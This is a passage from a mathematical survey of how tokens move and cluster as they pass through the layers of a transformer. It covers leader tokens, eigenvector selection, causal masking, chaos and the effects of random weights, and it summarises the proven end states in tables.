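| 0.5 | 0.132, 0.279, 0.590 | 1.69 | 0.000, 0.023, 0.977 |
| 2 | 0.002, 0.047, 0.950 | 3.92 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 |

The attention matrix approaches

$$P^*=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The limiting attention matrix is Boolean, with every entry 0 or 1, and has rank 2. Its ones are in the columns of the two outermost tokens, which Geshkovski and colleagues call leaders. The middle token ends up attending only to the leader on its right. The weight it gives to other tokens falls from 0.41 to 0.023 and then to 0.000003 in the third layer, so the convergence is doubly exponential.

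The general theorem covers any number of distinct tokens on a line, provided that $V$ and $QK$ are positive. In the limit, every token attends only to the leftmost or only to the rightmost token, with at most one exception. For example, if three tokens start at −1, 0 and 1, the middle one has a score of zero with every token, so it gives each a weight of one third and never moves. For almost all starting positions, there is no exception, and the limiting attention matrix has rank 1 or 2. The rank is 1 in cases such as when all tokens start on the same side of zero, because they all end up attending only to the token farthest from zero.

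Vaswani and colleagues observed that some words in a sentence attract most of the attention. Geshkovski and colleagues connect the leaders with this observation and suggest that leaders carry the most information. The theorem proves only that leaders are the outermost tokens. How training has placed the tokens determines whether the outermost ones are also the most informative.

### Polytopes and hyperplanes

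Without normalisation the tokens usually grow exponentially, so Geshkovski and colleagues divide out the growth and study the rescaled tokens $z_i=e^{-tV}x_i$. These obey

$$\dot z_i=\sum_jP_{ij}V(z_j-z_i).$$

For $V=I$, each rescaled token moves toward a weighted average of the others, so the tokens' convex hull can only shrink, and it converges to a polytope. If $Q^\top K$ is positive definite, every token provably converges either to a point on the boundary of this polytope or to the origin. In simulations, random tokens went to the corners, and there were far fewer corners than tokens. The initial tokens and $Q^\top K$ determine the polytope, but Geshkovski and colleagues know no way to predict it without running the dynamics.

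These clusters never merge, although $V=I$ leads to a single cluster on the sphere. The difference comes from the tokens' lengths. The score of $i$ for $j$ is $e^{2t}\langle Qz_i,Kz_j\rangle$ in terms of the rescaled tokens, so the inverse temperature in effect grows like $e^{2t}$. Clusters on the sphere take a time exponential in the inverse temperature to merge. Without normalisation, the inverse temperature rises so fast that the attraction between clusters dies out before they can merge.

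A more general theorem requires the eigenvalue of $V$ with the largest absolute value to be real, positive and simple, and its eigenvector $\varphi$ to satisfy $\langle Q\varphi,K\varphi\rangle > 0$. The component of the tokens along $\varphi$ then grows fastest and eventually determines all the attention weights, as in the one-dimensional case. The rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. There are usually only two, because the third passes through the origin and appears only for exceptional initial positions.

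A hyperplane is a much weaker cluster than a corner, because its tokens agree in one coordinate and can differ in all the others. If $V$ is symmetric, though, the component of the original token $x_i$ along $\varphi$ grows faster than all the others, so a token on either of the two outer hyperplanes ends up pointing along $\varphi$ or $-\varphi$. Scaling those tokens to length one would therefore leave at most two opposite clusters.

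If several eigenvectors share the leading eigenvalue, the two results combine. Along those eigenvectors, the rescaled tokens approach the boundary of a polytope or the origin, while the theorem does not restrict the remaining coordinates. Geshkovski and colleagues conjecture that if $k$ eigenvalues, leading or not, have positive real part, then each token takes one of at most three sets of values in $k$ coordinates. With $V=-I$ and $Q^\top K=I$, all tokens shrink to the origin.

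Some value matrices of the trained model ALBERT satisfied the condition on the leading eigenvalue, and about 14% of random matrices in dimension 128 did too.

### Which eigenvector wins on the sphere

On the sphere, the argument for tokens that start in one hemisphere requires only that attention weights be positive, so it holds for any query and key matrices when $V=I$. A different value matrix changes the problem because even a token that attends only to itself moves at velocity $\mathbf P_x^\perp Vx$.

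Kuehn and Yoon (2026), in *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics*, assume that $Q^\top K=V$ and that $V$ is symmetric. An interaction energy still exists in this case, with $\langle x_i,Vx_j\rangle$ in place of $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$. Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of $V$, and let $p_k$ be the squared component of a token along the $k$-th eigenvector, so that the $p_k$ sum to one. If all tokens coincide, then

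$$p_k(t)=\frac{p_k(0)e^{2\lambda_kt}}{\sum_lp_l(0)e^{2\lambda_lt}}.$$

Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, to model the shares of competing types that reproduce at different rates. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 and the first starts with a 10% share, that share reaches 50% at $t=2.2$ and 99% at $t=6.8$, so the cluster turns toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

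Whether the tokens form one cluster in the first place is a separate matter. Kuehn and Yoon derive a stability criterion for states in which some tokens sit at an eigenvector and the rest at the opposite point. For two equal groups at the ends of the leading eigenvector, with $\lambda_1>0$ and second-largest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$, their criterion reduces to

$$\lambda_2<\lambda_1\tanh(\beta\lambda_1).$$

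With eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, two opposite clusters are stable when $\beta$ exceeds 0.55. For the identity matrix, $\lambda_2=\lambda_1$ and the condition always fails, consistent with the single-cluster theorem. The identity is a special case because it acts the same way in every direction, so nothing holds a cluster in place. A dominant eigenvector, by contrast, holds clusters at both of its ends.

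Kuehn and Yoon also prove two global results. If $\lambda_1$ is positive and larger than every other eigenvalue in absolute value, tokens that start in a suitable cone on one side of the sphere all converge to the leading eigenvector. If all eigenvalues are negative, two tokens generically end at opposite points along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. For more than two tokens, they prove only local stability in this case.

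### Large inverse temperature

In *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026) drop the condition $Q^\top K=V$ but consider infinitely many tokens and large $\beta$. They give a rate for the alignment phase that Bruno and colleagues described. They assume that $Q^\top K$ is invertible, that $VK^\top Q$ is symmetric, and that the starting density is positive everywhere, with not too much mass near the directions perpendicular to the top eigenspace $E$ of $VK^\top Q$.

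Let $\mu_E$ be the distribution obtained by projecting every initial token onto $E$ and rescaling it to length one. Then

$$W_2(\mu_t,\mu_E)\le2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\beta+1)}{\beta}}\,\bigl(e^{C_1t}-e^{C_0t}\bigr)+Ce^{-ct}.$$

The last term describes the approach to $E$, which occurs at a rate $c$ proportional to the gap between the two largest distinct eigenvalues. The other term bounds the error from treating $\beta$ as infinite. It grows with time, so the estimate is useful only up to times of order $\log\beta$.

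If $E$ is a line, the tokens gather at two opposite points, but if $E$ is a plane, they spread around a circle and need not form clusters. The theorem therefore proves that the tokens end up in fewer dimensions, but not that they merge.

Alcalde and colleagues consider these early times the most relevant for networks of finite depth. The bound is informative only for very large $\beta$, because two distributions on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, and the factor multiplying the growing term is still 0.68 at $\beta=30$ and 0.17 at $\beta=1{,}000$.

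Their simulations with 2,000 tokens at $\beta=30$ show the effect clearly, but also show that it can be temporary. In one run, $E$ was a plane and $V$ had a single leading eigenvector outside it. The tokens first gathered near the circle, then left it and clustered at the two ends of that eigenvector. Alcalde and colleagues conjecture that an eigenspace of $V$ governs the final phase for some choices of weights.

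### Whole layers instead of continuous time

Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, works with separate layers,

$$x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\eta V\sum_jA_{ij}x_j}{\bigl\|x_i+\eta V\sum_jA_{ij}x_j\bigr\|},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the attention update. He finds four kinds of resting state. All tokens can coincide, or they can split between two opposite points, and in both cases they must lie along an eigenvector of $V$. In polygonal states the influences on each token cancel. The remaining states have clusters that are not opposite.

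For symmetric $V$ with a simple, positive largest eigenvalue, the only stable single cluster lies along the corresponding eigenvector. Because of the residual connection, the relevant eigenvalue is the most positive one, even if a negative eigenvalue has a greater absolute value. With $\eta=0.3$ and eigenvalues 1 and −1.5, each layer multiplies a single cluster's components along the two eigenvectors by 1.3 and 0.55 before rescaling. Without the residual connection, the factors would be 0.3 and −0.45, and the component along the second eigenvector would come to dominate.

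When attention is uniform ($\beta=0$), Altafini proves that tokens converge to one point from almost every starting configuration, provided that $2\eta|\lambda|<1$ for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $V$. A full layer has $\eta=1$, so the condition becomes $|\lambda|<0.5$. With softmax attention, states with two opposite clusters can also be stable, as in continuous time.

The analysis extends to several heads by replacing $V$ with a single matrix that combines the value matrices of all heads with the output matrix. When Altafini ran this model with ALBERT's trained weights, the tokens converged to one point along the principal eigenvector of the combined matrix. The experiment omitted the feed-forward layers and replaced layer normalisation with rescaling to length one, so it isolates the effect of ALBERT's attention weights.

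### Tokens that never come to rest

An interaction energy forces tokens to settle. On the sphere, the known energy requires $Q^\top K=V$ with $V$ symmetric, which training does not enforce. In *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, Mireles James (2026) studies how three tokens on a circle or ellipse can move without this condition.

Suppose that $V$ has complex eigenvalues $a\pm i\kappa$ and all three tokens coincide. Mireles James proves that the cluster then circles forever with period $2\pi/\kappa$, for any query and key matrices and any $\beta$. If $a>0$, the rotating cluster attracts nearby tokens, and if $a<0$, it repels them. For eigenvalues $1\pm i$, each revolution takes 6.3 units of time and shrinks small differences between the tokens to 0.2% of their previous size. The tokens therefore become identical, as they would at a fixed point,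 even though their common direction keeps changing.

Other weights prevent clustering as well. Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*, study linear attention, which uses the score itself as the weight instead of its exponential:

$$\dot x_k=\mathbf P_{x_k}^\perp\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\langle Qx_k,Kx_j\rangle Vx_j\Bigr).$$

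Reversing the sign of $x_j$ leaves this expression unchanged, so a token at $-x_j$ exerts the same pull as one at $x_j$. Clustering in this model therefore means that the tokens gather at two opposite points. On the circle, Li and colleagues double each angle and obtain a form of the Kuramoto model that a few equations describe completely, for any weight matrices.

If $Q^\top K=I$ and $V$ is a quarter turn, two tokens separated by an angle $\delta$ both rotate at speed $\tfrac12(1+\cos^2\delta)$, so tokens that start 40° apart stay 40° apart.

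Li and colleagues prove results for linear attention on the circle, with infinitely many tokens that start in a special family of distributions. For $V=I$ and a broad class of query and key matrices, the tokens cluster and converge. Certain other pairs of matrices produce clusters that never stop moving, and a family that includes the 90-degree rotation produces neither clusters nor convergence. In this last case, a conserved quantity, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, prevents the tokens from settling. For some of the matrices, starting distributions close to the special family lead to the same outcome. Simulations showed similar behaviour in higher dimensions and with softmax attention, which the proofs do not cover.

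With softmax attention and three tokens, Mireles James also found strong numerical evidence of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting positions grow exponentially. Three angles are the fewest for which a system of this kind can be chaotic. He then coupled many such triples through masked attention with several heads. In one system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 Lyapunov exponents he computed, which measure these growth rates, were above 0.01. A difference that grows at a rate of 0.01 takes 100 units of time to grow by a factor of $e$, so the slower of these instabilities would have little effect in a network of a few dozen layers. He chose the weights to produce this behaviour and did not test whether training leads to similar weights.

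### Causal attention and the first token

Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, adapt the sphere model to causal masking by ending each sum at the token's own position:

$$\dot x_k=\mathbf P_{x_k}^\perp\Bigl(\frac1{Z_k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{\beta\langle Qx_k,Kx_j\rangle}Vx_j\Bigr),\qquad Z_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{\beta\langle Qx_k,Kx_j\rangle}.$$

Causal masking removes the gradient-flow structure. When tokens move to increase a shared energy, if moving token 1 changes the force on token 2, then moving token 2 also changes the force on token 1. Under a causal mask, token 1 affects token 2 without being affected by it. Łojasiewicz's inequality can therefore no longer be used to prove that the tokens converge.

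Causal masking makes it possible to solve for the tokens in order. The first token attends only to itself, so it obeys $\dot x_1=\mathbf P_{x_1}^\perp Vx_1$ and approaches the eigenvectors of $V$ whose eigenvalues have the largest real part. If $V=I$, it stays at its initial position.

In that case, let $\theta$ be the angle between the first two tokens and $a$ the attention weight that the second gives to the first. Then

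$$\dot\theta=-a\sin\theta.$$

Since $a$ is always positive, the second token converges to the first unless it starts at the opposite point. Once the earlier tokens have gathered, each later token is in nearly the same situation. Karagodin and colleagues make this argument rigorous, proving that for $V=I$ and arbitrary query and key matrices, tokens from almost every initial configuration converge to the initial position of the first token. The proof requires only that the attention weights be positive and vary smoothly with the tokens' positions.

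For full attention, the corresponding theorems for almost every starting configuration restrict $Q^\top K$, so the causal theorem is stronger. It also identifies the point to which the tokens converge. At infinite depth, the tokens would retain information only about the first token. Many language models place the same start marker before every text, so their final state in this model would not depend on the text.

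As with full attention, the collapse can take extremely long. In a simulation of 200 tokens on the circle with $\beta=64$ and identity matrices, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and hardly moved until at least time 500. Karagodin and colleagues relate the cluster centres to Alfréd Rényi's parking problem, in which cars park one after another at random places along a street wherever they still fit. Each token in turn becomes a centre if it lies more than a distance $\delta$ from all earlier centres. They take $\delta=4/\sqrt\beta$, which is 0.5 radians here. Rényi showed that the cars fill about 75% of a long street, which implies about nine centres on the circle, slightly more than the seven clusters in the simulation.

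The evidence that these centres become clusters is mainly numerical. A proof exists for a stricter kind of centre, a token that starts far from every earlier token and not only from earlier centres. Such tokens stay almost still for a long time because all the tokens they can attend to are far away, but they do not account for all the clusters. On the sphere in dimension $d$, the number of centres of either kind grows like $\beta^{(d-1)/2}$.

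### Two opposite clusters under a causal mask

For value matrices other than the identity, Karagodin and colleagues conjecture the outcome from simulations with 32 tokens. If several eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue and it is positive, the tokens should meet at one point. If there is only one such eigenvector $\xi$, they should end at $\xi$ and $-\xi$. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, the tokens repel one another and should form loose clouds. Some of ALBERT's attention heads have such value matrices.

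Two tokens on the circle show why opposite clusters can survive. Let $V$ have eigenvalues $\lambda_1>\lambda_2$, let $Q=K=I$, and put the first token at $\xi$. If $c$ is the cosine between the second token and $\xi$, then

$$\dot c=(1-a)(1-c^2)\Bigl[\lambda_1e^{\beta(c-1)}+(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)c\Bigr],$$

where $a$ is again the weight on the first token. The first term in the brackets is the pull of the first token, and the other term is the second token's own drift toward the nearer end of the leading eigenvector. For $\lambda_1=1$, $\lambda_2=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the two balance at $c=-0.46$, or 118° from $\xi$. A second token that starts closer joins the first, and one that starts farther away goes to $-\xi$. A token placed at random on the circle has a 35% chance of ending at $-\xi$. If $V=I$, the drift term vanishes and the tokens always meet.

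Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove part of the conjecture for any number of tokens in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, and they allow the weights to change with depth. They compare the balance point to a hilltop from which a ball rolls to one side or the other. Changing the weights moves the hilltop, and if it keeps moving fast enough, it can trap the ball between the two ends. They therefore assume that the weights approach a limit.

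The value matrix must also be symmetric, with distinct eigenvalues, fixed eigenvectors and a positive largest eigenvalue in the limit. The matrix $Q^\top K$ must not mix the leading eigenvector with the other directions, and on those directions it must act as a multiple of the identity plus an antisymmetric matrix. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to satisfy these conditions exactly.

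The paper presents the result as convergence to two clusters, but the theorem in its main text is weaker. Under that theorem, if all earlier tokens converge to $\xi$ or $-\xi$, then the next one comes arbitrarily close to one of these points at arbitrarily late times, except on a single trajectory. The token could still move away between those times. It does converge if its distance from the line through $\pm\xi$ shrinks more slowly than the remaining errors of the earlier tokens.

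Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the two-cluster result can fail if the largest eigenvalue is negative. In the two-token equation with $\lambda_1=-1$, $\lambda_2=-1.5$ and $\beta=4$, a second token that starts within 87° of the first, but not on it, comes to rest 41° away from it, at neither $\xi$ nor $-\xi$.

In their simulations, tokens in 2, 3, 32 and 128 dimensions gathered at two opposite points over 200 layers whose weights met the assumptions. Another simulation used grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values, as in Llama 3. With random weights, 64 tokens in two dimensions mostly formed two opposite clusters. This run had 5,000 identical layers, so it supports the predicted end state but is not evidence that a network of ordinary depth would reach it.

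All the proofs that tokens on the sphere converge to a single cluster from almost every starting configuration assume an identity value matrix or uniform attention. The table lists the main results with and without normalisation.

| Assumption on the weights | Proved end state | Single cluster forced? |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, $V=I$, $Q^\top K$ positive definite | Rescaled tokens on the boundary of a polytope or at the origin | No |
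| No normalisation, leading eigenvalue of $V$ simple and positive, with a positive score along its eigenvector | Rescaled tokens on at most three parallel hyperplanes | No |
| No normalisation, $V=-I$, $Q^\top K=I$ | All tokens at the origin | Yes |
| Sphere, $V=I$, any $Q$ and $K$ | One point, if all tokens start in one hemisphere | Yes, from such starts |
| Sphere, $Q^\top K=V$ symmetric, dominant positive eigenvalue | Leading eigenvector, from starts in a suitable cone; two opposite clusters can also be stable | No |
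| Sphere, $Q^\top K=V$ symmetric, all eigenvalues negative, two tokens | Opposite points, from generic starts | No |
| Sphere, large $\beta$, infinitely many tokens, $VK^\top Q$ symmetric | Close to the top eigenspace of $VK^\top Q$ up to times of order $\log\beta$; final state unknown | No |
| Separate layers, uniform attention, symmetric $V$ with a simple positive largest eigenvalue, small steps | One end of the leading eigenvector | Yes, from almost every start |
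| Three tokens on a circle, $V$ with complex eigenvalues of positive real part | A rotating cluster that attracts nearby starts | Only from nearby starts |
| Linear attention on a circle, $Q^\top K=I$, $V$ a quarter turn | No clusters and no convergence, for a special family of starts | No |
| Causal mask, $V=I$, any $Q$ and $K$ | Initial position of the first token | Yes, from almost every start |
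| Causal mask, symmetric $V$ with a positive largest eigenvalue, restricted $Q^\top K$ | If earlier tokens converge to $\pm\xi$, the next repeatedly approaches $\xi$ or $-\xi$ | No |

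## Theorems for networks with random weights

Most of the theorems so far use the same weight matrices in every layer. Before training, however, a transformer's weight matrices all contain independent random numbers with mean zero. The weights in one layer are therefore unrelated to those in the next, and a value matrix is as likely to push a token in one direction as in the opposite one. Using the identity matrix in every layer describes such a network poorly.

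### How random steps add up

A hundred steps in the same direction cover a hundred times the length of one step, but steps in independent random directions partly cancel, so a hundred of them typically cover only ten times that length. The distance then grows with the square root of the number of steps. The right size for the residual update in a network of $L$ layers therefore depends on whether the layers share their weights. The table gives the typical distance covered in 100 layers.

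| Size of each update | Same direction in every layer | Independent direction in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| $1/L=0.01$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| $1/\sqrt L=0.1$ | 10 | 1 |

With constant weights and updates of size $1/L$, the layers approach an ordinary differential equation such as SA as $L$ grows. With independent weights, updates of this size cancel out, and the tokens do not move in the limit. Updates of size $1/\sqrt L$ keep the random movement at a fixed size and lead to a stochastic differential equation. The equation is driven by Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the length of the interval.

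### Rank collapse before training

In 2022, Noci and colleagues highlighted rank collapse at initialisation, which can stall training, in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*. If all tokens coincide, their weighted average is the same whatever the attention weights are. Changing the query or key matrix then leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the gradients for these matrices are zero and training cannot adjust them.

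One remedy is to multiply the attention update by $1/\sqrt L$ before adding it to the token. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, point out that Noci and colleagues still observed partial clustering with this factor. This is because, in the stochastic limit, a network of $L$ layers covers one unit of time however large $L$ is. Extra depth therefore no longer adds to the clustering, but the clustering within that unit of time remains.

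### Noise that all tokens share

The model of Fedorov and colleagues has a single attention head, a residual connection and rescaling to length one after each update, without feed-forward layers. The query and key matrices stay fixed. Every layer draws a new value matrix $V$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and applies

$$x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\frac1{\sqrt L}Va_i}{\bigl\|x_i+\frac1{\sqrt L}Va_i\bigr\|},$$

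where $a_i$ is the attention average of the tokens under either SA or USA, before multiplication by $V$. As $L$ goes to infinity, the tokens follow

$$dx_i=\sigma\,\mathbf P_{x_i}^{\perp}(dW_t\,a_i)-\frac{(d-1)\sigma^2}{2}\|a_i\|^2x_i\,dt.$$

Here $W_t$ is a matrix of independent Brownian motions. The last term keeps the tokens on the sphere. A step of length $h$ tangent to the sphere lengthens a unit vector by about $h^2/2$. With $h$ of order $1/\sqrt L$, these increases add up to a fixed amount over $L$ layers, and normalisation removes them. If the entries of $V$ are bounded and have mean zero, the limit depends on them only through their variance.

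The noise is common to all tokens because the same $W_t$ appears in every token's equation. Two tokens at the same point have the same attention average, so they move identically and stay together forever. Earlier models of noisy transformers instead gave each token its own independent noise, which would immediately separate two coinciding tokens. Fedorov and colleagues observe that the architecture does not produce such independent noise, because a layer applies the same value matrix to all its tokens.

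### Two tokens end together or opposite

For two distinct tokens with $Q^\top K=I$, Fedorov and colleagues prove that only two outcomes are possible. The tokens either converge to each other or become opposite. Convergence to each other always has positive probability, and it is certain if

$$d-2\ge\cosh(2\beta).$$

If $d-2<\cosh(2\beta)$, the tokens become opposite with positive probability. With identity value matrices, by contrast, two tokens end up opposite only if they start exactly opposite.

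The boundary comes from a competition near the opposite state. Let $p$ be the attention weight each token gives itself and $q$ the weight it gives the other, and let $\delta$ be the small angle by which the tokens miss being opposite. Their equation for the cosine implies that $\log\delta$ changes at the average rate

$$\sigma^2\bigl[(d-2)\,2pq-(p^2+q^2)\bigr].$$

Opposite tokens have scores of $\beta$ with themselves and $-\beta$ with each other, so $p/q=e^{2\beta}$ and $(p^2+q^2)/(2pq)=\cosh(2\beta)$. The mixing term $2pq$ pushes the tokens away from being opposite, and its effect grows with the dimension. At large $\beta$ each token attends almost only to itself, so the mixing becomes too weak to separate them from this opposite arrangement.

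The critical value of $\beta$ is 0.66 in dimension 4, 1.38 in dimension 10 and 3.67 in dimension 768. Just above this value, the opposite outcome is still rare. For two tokens that start at right angles in dimension 4, the formula in the proof gives this outcome a probability of about 8% at $\beta=1$ and 25% at $\beta=2$, approaching 50% as $\beta$ grows.

Fedorov and colleagues checked the boundary by simulating the separate layers in dimensions 4 to 10, with 40,000 random starts for each combination of dimension and $\beta$. The opposite outcome appeared close to the predicted value. These runs lasted 500 units of time, or 50,000 layers, so they test the final state rather than what a network of ordinary depth would reach.

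### More tokens, and a test on images

The proof covers only two tokens. In simulations with more tokens in dimension 4, a positive fraction of runs ended with at least one opposite pair once $\beta$ was large enough. With 50 tokens at $\beta=5$, this fraction stayed stable after the clusters formed. Fedorov and colleagues conjecture that the opposite groups are permanent.

Common noise can prevent all tokens from becoming identical, but it does not prevent rank collapse, because tokens in two opposite groups still form a matrix of rank one. With two such groups, the gradients for the query and key matrices need not vanish, because the average of two opposite vectors depends on their attention weights.

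The noise also shortened the long metastable periods that identity value matrices produce at large $\beta$. At $\beta=4.5$, 50 tokens with constant identity value matrices remained in a metastable state, while those with random value matrices reached their final clusters much sooner. A random value matrix pushes every token independently of the weak attraction between distant clusters.

To study a mixture of constant and random weights, Fedorov and colleagues replace the value matrix with a multiple of the identity, which makes the update weight $1/L+\varepsilon v/\sqrt L$. Here $v$ is random with mean zero and variance one, and changes from layer to layer. For two tokens under USA with $Q^\top K=I$, they prove that the tokens always merge if $\varepsilon^2<2e^{-\beta}$ and always become opposite if $\varepsilon^2>2e^{-\beta}$.

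This threshold follows from the angle $\theta$ between the tokens. An update of weight $\omega$ multiplies $\tan(\theta/2)$ by

$$\frac{1+\omega(a-b)}{1+\omega(a+b)},\qquad a=\tfrac12e^\beta,\quad b=\tfrac12e^{\beta\cos\theta}.$$

Expanding the logarithm to second order in $\omega$ and averaging over $v$ gives a drift of $2b(a\varepsilon^2-1)$ per unit of time. Its sign does not depend on the angle, so the tokens move toward the same outcome from every starting position. The threshold is exponentially small because $a$ grows like $e^\beta$ under USA. Under SA, the weight $p$, which never exceeds one, replaces $a$, and the same calculation shows that the tokens merge for every $\beta$ if $\varepsilon\le1$.

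Fedorov and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with five random seeds. The classifiers had 128 attention layers, tokens of dimension 96 and no feed-forward layers. They reached higher validation accuracy when their value matrices were initialized as independent random matrices than when all were initialized as the identity.

The two kinds of network also differed in the size of their initial updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. The random entries had standard deviation 1, so a random value matrix lengthened a typical vector by a factor of about $\sqrt{96}\approx10$, while the identity left its length unchanged. Higher accuracy also does not establish that opposite clusters caused the improvement.

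### When every attention matrix is random

In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) draw the query, key and value matrices independently for every layer and head. Each layer averages the outputs of its $H$ heads and multiplies the average by a residual scale $\eta$. The title refers to homogenisation, a method physicists use to replace a finely varied material with a uniform one that behaves the same way at large scales.

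Each head's output can be split into its average over the random weights and a random remainder. The averages accumulate over $L$ layers to order $\eta L$. The remainders partly cancel across the $H$ heads and $L$ layers, so for fixed weight variances they accumulate only to order $\eta\sqrt{L/H}$. If $\eta\sqrt{L/H}$ goes to zero while $\eta L$ stays fixed, the limit is an ordinary differential equation. If both stay fixed, the limit is a stochastic equation with common noise.

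Standard Gaussian initialisation gives the value matrices mean zero, so the average part vanishes. All movement then comes from the noise, and with the usual variance of $1/d$ the number that measures it is approximately

$$\tau=\frac{\eta^2L}{H}.$$

For small $\beta$ and large $d$, Koubbi and colleagues prove that the mean cosine $u$ over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself, closely follows $\dot u=u(1-u)$ when the tokens start with positive cosines. Starting from $u=0.1$, it reaches 0.23 at $\tau=1$, 0.94 at $\tau=5$ and 0.9996 at $\tau=10$. With one head, $\eta=1/\sqrt L$ gives $\tau=1$ at every depth, so the tokens again cluster only partially. A smaller residual scale reduces $\tau$ further. The benefit of additional heads depends on the model averaging their outputs. In ordinary transformers, the output matrix usually keeps the combined size of the heads' outputs about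 the same regardless of the number of heads.

Sharper attention should also slow clustering. If every pair of tokens starts with the same cosine $\gamma$, it approximately obeys

$$\dot\gamma=(1-\gamma)\bigl[\gamma(1-f)+g\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the expected sum of a token's squared attention weights, and $g$ is the expected overlap between the weights of two different tokens. If each token attends to a single target, $f$ is 1 and the first term in the square brackets vanishes, leaving $g$, which is then the probability that two tokens attend to the same target. Koubbi and colleagues estimate this probability at about $1/n$ for $n$ tokens. Similar tokens attend to the same target more often, so the estimate applies best to tokens nearly at right angles. As long as $\gamma$ starts above zero, it still eventually rises to 1.

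The theorem gives little support for this slowdown. Under the usual initialisation, a typical score has size $\beta/\sqrt d$, and tokens have no built-in preference for themselves, unlike in SA. Attention is therefore sharp only when $\beta$ is well above $\sqrt d$. But the constant in the error bound grows with $\beta^2n/d$, and when this quantity is of order one, typical scores are of order $1/\sqrt n$ and attention is almost uniform. For sharp attention and many tokens, the equation for $\gamma$ implies the slowdown, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network follows this equation.

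Another theorem applies directly to large $\beta$, with infinitely many tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere. It shows that the cosine between two tokens hardly changes over times much shorter than $d$. So in dimension 768, a network that covers one unit of time would leave its tokens almost where they started.

The result assumes, without proof, that the density of tokens stays smooth and between fixed positive bounds at all times. This is plausible during the initial slow movement but cannot remain true once clusters form, because in high dimensions such a density keeps nearly all pairs of tokens at close to right angles.

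### Random feed-forward layers

In *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026), the randomness comes from the feed-forward layers, while the attention matrices stay the same throughout the network. Attention updates have size $1/L$ and feed-forward updates $1/\sqrt L$, so attention gives the deterministic part of the limit and the feed-forward layers give the noise. A feed-forward layer acts on each token separately but applies the same random function to all of them, so it produces common noise.

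Let $\kappa(c)$ be the covariance, in each coordinate, between the pushes that two tokens with cosine $c$ receive. If attention is absent, the logarithm of the distance between two nearby tokens changes at the average rate

$$\lambda_1=\frac{d-3}{2}\kappa'(1)-\frac{d-1}{2}\kappa(1).$$

The variance $\kappa(1)$ measures the size of the push that nearby tokens share, which brings them together by moving both toward the same direction on the sphere. The push also changes with position, which separates them, and the slope $\kappa'(1)$ measures how quickly it changes.

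Agazzi and colleagues prove exponential clustering on average, for any number of tokens and from any starting positions, under the stronger condition

$$(d-1)\kappa'(1)<(d-3)\kappa(1).$$

The random function must also not be odd, meaning that it must not always give opposite tokens opposite pushes. The measure of progress is the gap between the interaction energy and its maximum. This gap is zero only when all tokens coincide. If attention alone increases the gap at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$ times its size, and the noise decreases it at a rate greater than $\varepsilon$ times its size, the expected gap shrinks exponentially. With identity matrices, $\varepsilon$ is zero. The theorem also covers attention that weakly repels tokens.

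Because SA has saddles, such a rate cannot hold for every initial configuration, but common noise that satisfies the conditions moves the tokens away from the saddles.

The bias terms, which are the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the feed-forward layer, determine whether the condition holds for the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. If $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$ are the variances of the inner and outer biases, the condition is

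$$\sigma_U^2+2\sigma_W^2>\frac{2}{d(d-3)}.$$

In dimension 768, the right side is only about $3.4\times10^{-6}$, but the condition fails if the biases are exactly zero. Nearby tokens still approach each other under the noise alone, but at a rate of $1/(2d)$, so in dimension 768 their distance takes about 1,500 units of time to shrink by a factor of $e$.

### Why noise separates tokens in one model and merges them in another

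These results differ because the noise affects opposite tokens differently. In the model of Fedorov and colleagues with $Q^\top K=I$, two opposite tokens have opposite attention averages. The value matrix is linear, so it gives them opposite pushes and they remain opposite. A ReLU layer generally gives opposite tokens pushes that are not opposite, so they stop being opposite.

Agazzi and colleagues show both cases in a simulation with 64 tokens in dimension 4, without attention or biases. After 2,000 layers, the tokens had gathered into localised clusters with ReLU and at two opposite points with tanh, which is an odd function.

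*Random Quadratic Form with random forcing* (Shalova, 2026) isolates the same effect in random linear layers without attention. If the layers have no biases, any two tokens either merge or end up opposite each other. Random biases of relative size $\gamma$ add the same vector to every token, which pushes opposite tokens toward the same side. For any $\gamma > 0$, all tokens eventually merge.

The tokens can take a long time to merge. They first approach two opposite points, on a time scale of $\log(1/\gamma)$, and the two groups then merge at a rate of about $\tfrac12\gamma^2(d-1)$. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $d=96$, the first time scale is 4.6 units, while the merger takes about 210 units to reduce the remaining distance by a factor of $e$.

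By the same reasoning, biases would make the opposite state in the model of Fedorov and colleagues temporary. This is an inference from Shalova's result, which does not include attention, but it suggests that the permanent separation depends on an exact symmetry that a complete transformer layer usually lacks.

### From initialisation to trained networks

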